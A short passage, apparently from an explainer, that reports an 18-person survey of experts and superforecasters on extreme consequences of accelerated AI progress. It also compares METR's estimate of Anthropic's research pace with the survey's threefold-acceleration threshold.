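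The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap did not close. The experts generally took such an acceleration to imply human-level AI, whereas the superforecasters were split on this and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent extreme effects. The survey had only 18 participants, and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, so a few different participants could have changed the medians substantially.

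METR's later estimate for Anthropic, about twice the earlier pace, is still well short of the survey's threshold, which is an average of three times the 2018–2024 pace over two years. For those two years to end before 2029, they must begin before January 2027. If progress began that period at twice the 2018–2024 pace and sped up exponentially, it would have to reach about 4.3 times the 2018–2024 pace by the end to meet the threshold.
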